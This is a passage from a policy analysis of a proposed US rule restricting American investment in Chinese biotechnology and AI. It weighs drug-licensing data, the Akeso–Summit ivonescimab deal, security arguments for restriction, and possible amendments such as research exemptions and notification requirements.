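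Other measures support this. Xinhua says a third of the world's innovative drugs in development come from China, and cites a government figure of more than $130 billion for overseas licensing deals in 2025. Pharmaceutical Executive's *What Steps US Regulators Are Taking to Promote Domestic Investment* (2026) puts agreements announced in the first five months of 2026 at $43 billion. Such totals normally include payments due only if a drug passes its trials or sells well. Since most experimental drugs fail, the companies will receive much less than these totals.

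The proposed rule would leave most of these licences alone. If Arcstone's estimate that it might affect 16% of large Chinese licences also holds for the 48% of large deals that came from China, the affected deals would make up about 8% of the world total:

0.48 × 0.16 ≈ 0.08

The two counts may define deals differently, so the comparison is rough. It also leaves out ordinary venture investments, which often pay for the research that later produces a drug worth licensing.

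The cancer drug ivonescimab shows how much research can cross the border through a licence. Akeso, a company in Guangdong, discovered the drug, and in 2022 it licensed the rights in the United States, Europe and some other markets to Summit Therapeutics, an American company. Summit agreed to pay $500 million upfront, partly in its own shares, and up to $5 billion in all. In a Chinese trial of 398 people with lung cancer, patients on ivonescimab typically went 11.1 months before the disease worsened or they died, compared with 5.8 months on Merck's Keytruda. Summit then took on trials that included patients outside China, because American regulators wanted evidence from such patients.

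Under the proposed rule, Summit could probably still make that deal, since it bought no stake in Akeso. But an American venture fund could not buy a stake in a similar Chinese company that was still young and had little to license. Jasmine Choi, an analyst at the advisory firm Eurasia Group, told AsiaOne that she expected the industry to move from early equity partnerships to narrower, later licences. That would reduce access to Chinese research at the stages with the "highest upside".

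American companies may also pay more for the drugs they obtain. An investor who backs a start-up early owns part of any success, while a drugmaker that waits for good trial results has to bid against its rivals. But the late buyer avoids paying for most of the failures. The loss is therefore largest for venture funds and small American companies, which cannot easily afford a drug once its value is clear. MichBio similarly says that smaller companies depend on outside capital and partnerships.

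European competitors could gain from the restrictions. Ma Ya, a partner at the law firm Freshfields, told AsiaOne that American companies would have to look for drugs at home or in countries that cannot match China's speed and low costs. Coke Morgan Stewart, the head of C4IP, warned that the restrictions could leave promising discoveries "in the hands of foreign competitors". Patients are affected less by who owns the rights to a drug than by whether somebody tests it and brings it to their country. If a Swiss company develops a Chinese drug as quickly as an American one would have, the restrictions do little harm to world research, though American investors lose a good deal.

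Beijing could interrupt these exchanges too. *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms* (Liu, 2026) reports that China's draft export controls cover proprietary technology for cell and gene therapy, drugs that silence genes, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. According to AsiaOne, one company with $100 million from American investors paused talks over an early gene therapy for kidney disease because of the Chinese draft. The talks later resumed. The pause cannot be attributed to the Treasury's proposal, although both governments have made such deals harder to plan.

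### The case for protection

Supporters of the rules can argue from the same licensing figures that if the Chinese share of large deals rose from nothing to almost half in five years, American drugmakers are coming to depend on research they do not control. China's draft export controls show that Beijing is prepared to limit access. A drugmaker that has closed its own discovery teams would need years to train new scientists and build up a stock of promising compounds.

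The investment firm RTW argues in *Why Restricting China Biotech Licensing Would Compromise American Leadership in Drug Development* that Chinese licences strengthen American companies, but it concedes that China has leverage over the physical supply of medicines. RTW invests in drug developers and has an interest in keeping licensing deals legal.

The proposed rule would restrict equity investment but not licences. An American company that owns a Chinese start-up may be able to move its research to Boston, while one that only licenses a drug may still rely on the Chinese company's factory and scientists. If the rule pushes investors from ownership to licences, it could increase the dependence on China that worries its supporters. To close this gap, John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to consider covering licences for drug patents, discovery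 platforms and manufacturing know-how, according to Fierce Biotech's *As China biotech crackdown calls reverberate in Washington, the pushback gets louder*. Covering licences would address dependence more directly but would harm research much more.

Shared research can also spread knowledge that has military uses. The Microsoft researchers who joined Megvii took their skills with them, and nobody could have predicted in 2015 which employers would benefit most. In biology, a team that learns to make a harmless virus better at entering human cells may gain skills that apply to a dangerous one. There is good reason for caution in fields with clear military uses, because officials cannot retrieve such knowledge once it has spread, whereas scientists can resume a lost collaboration if relations improve.

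The case for restricting research is weaker for insulin or crop-sorting software. Disrupted collaborations also do not always recover. A student who chooses Toronto over Boston may build her career in Canada, and her own students may never consider studying in the United States.

The third argument that the rules protect research is that American science may gain the capital that no longer goes to China. Moolenaar complained about empty American laboratories, and a fund that cannot invest in Suzhou might rent one of them. Whether research gains overall depends on costs. Suppose a fund has $100 million and can bring a drug to its first human trial for $10 million in Suzhou or $20 million in Boston. In Boston, it could pay for only five drugs instead of ten, but it would employ American scientists and keep their skills in the country.

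Some of the money kept out of China would not go to American research, since the programme does not require anyone to invest at home. A fund that specialises in Chinese drugs might return the capital to its investors, who could put it into property or shares. The argument that the rules protect American research would be more persuasive if the government also funded American laboratories, for example with the $15 billion over five years that the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology recommended.

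### Ways to limit the damage

Several changes to the proposed rule could preserve more research without giving up its security aims. They differ in which parts of the ecosystem they would protect and how easy they would be to enforce.

| Change | What it would protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limits on each covered activity | Ordinary drug development and harmless AI products | Technology can outgrow the limits |
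| An exemption for open research | Company laboratories that publish their work | Staff can take unpublished skills to another employer |
| An exemption for deals that bring foreign discoveries to the United States | American purchases of drug rights | The Chinese partner may gain money and expertise too |
| Notification before prohibition | Most investment ties, while officials gather evidence | A risky deal can close before officials see it |

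Technical limits would help most in biotechnology because, as Rhodium Group notes, most of the proposed bans there have none. The Treasury could, for example, restrict work on listed pathogens and exempt established medicines. Officials would have to update the limits regularly, as the failure of the AI compute threshold shows.

A research exemption could follow the model of export controls, which generally do not restrict basic and applied research that scientists intend to publish and are free to share. The United States and China similarly limited their scientific cooperation agreement to basic research when they renewed it for five years in December 2024. The Treasury could exempt investments in laboratories that publish their results and sell no products. It could also write its 2023 assurance about university collaborations into the final text, with almost no loss of security.

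Such an exemption would have allowed the work on ResNet, but it would not have stopped two of its authors from joining Megvii. The Treasury could reduce but not eliminate that risk by excluding laboratories that work on surveillance or weapons. A company might also claim to do open research while keeping the most valuable results to itself, so officials would need to check what its laboratory had published.

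C4IP wants the Treasury to treat dangerous deals differently from those that give American companies the rights to useful foreign discoveries. The distinction is easy to apply when an American company buys all the rights to a drug, but harder in a joint trial, where the American side learns about the drug and the Chinese side learns how to satisfy American regulators. Officials could exempt purchases of rights and still restrict training in sensitive manufacturing methods.

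Clearer boundaries would help even if the Treasury kept a broad ban. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have called for continuous dialogue and a clear line between security and development, according to Chen. They have an interest in continued cooperation, but the American studies support their call for a clear line, because scientists in those studies gave up lawful work when they feared investigation. A published list of permitted activities, with examples, would let university lawyers approve a joint paper without guessing.

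If the government required investors to report deals before deciding whether to ban them, it would gather evidence that neither side has now. For biotechnology, the Treasury could ask investors which trials their money would support, where the scientists would work and who would own the results. After two years, officials would know how often American money came with shared research and which projects had any plausible military use. They could still ban investment in work on dangerous pathogens from the start, because that risk is already clear.
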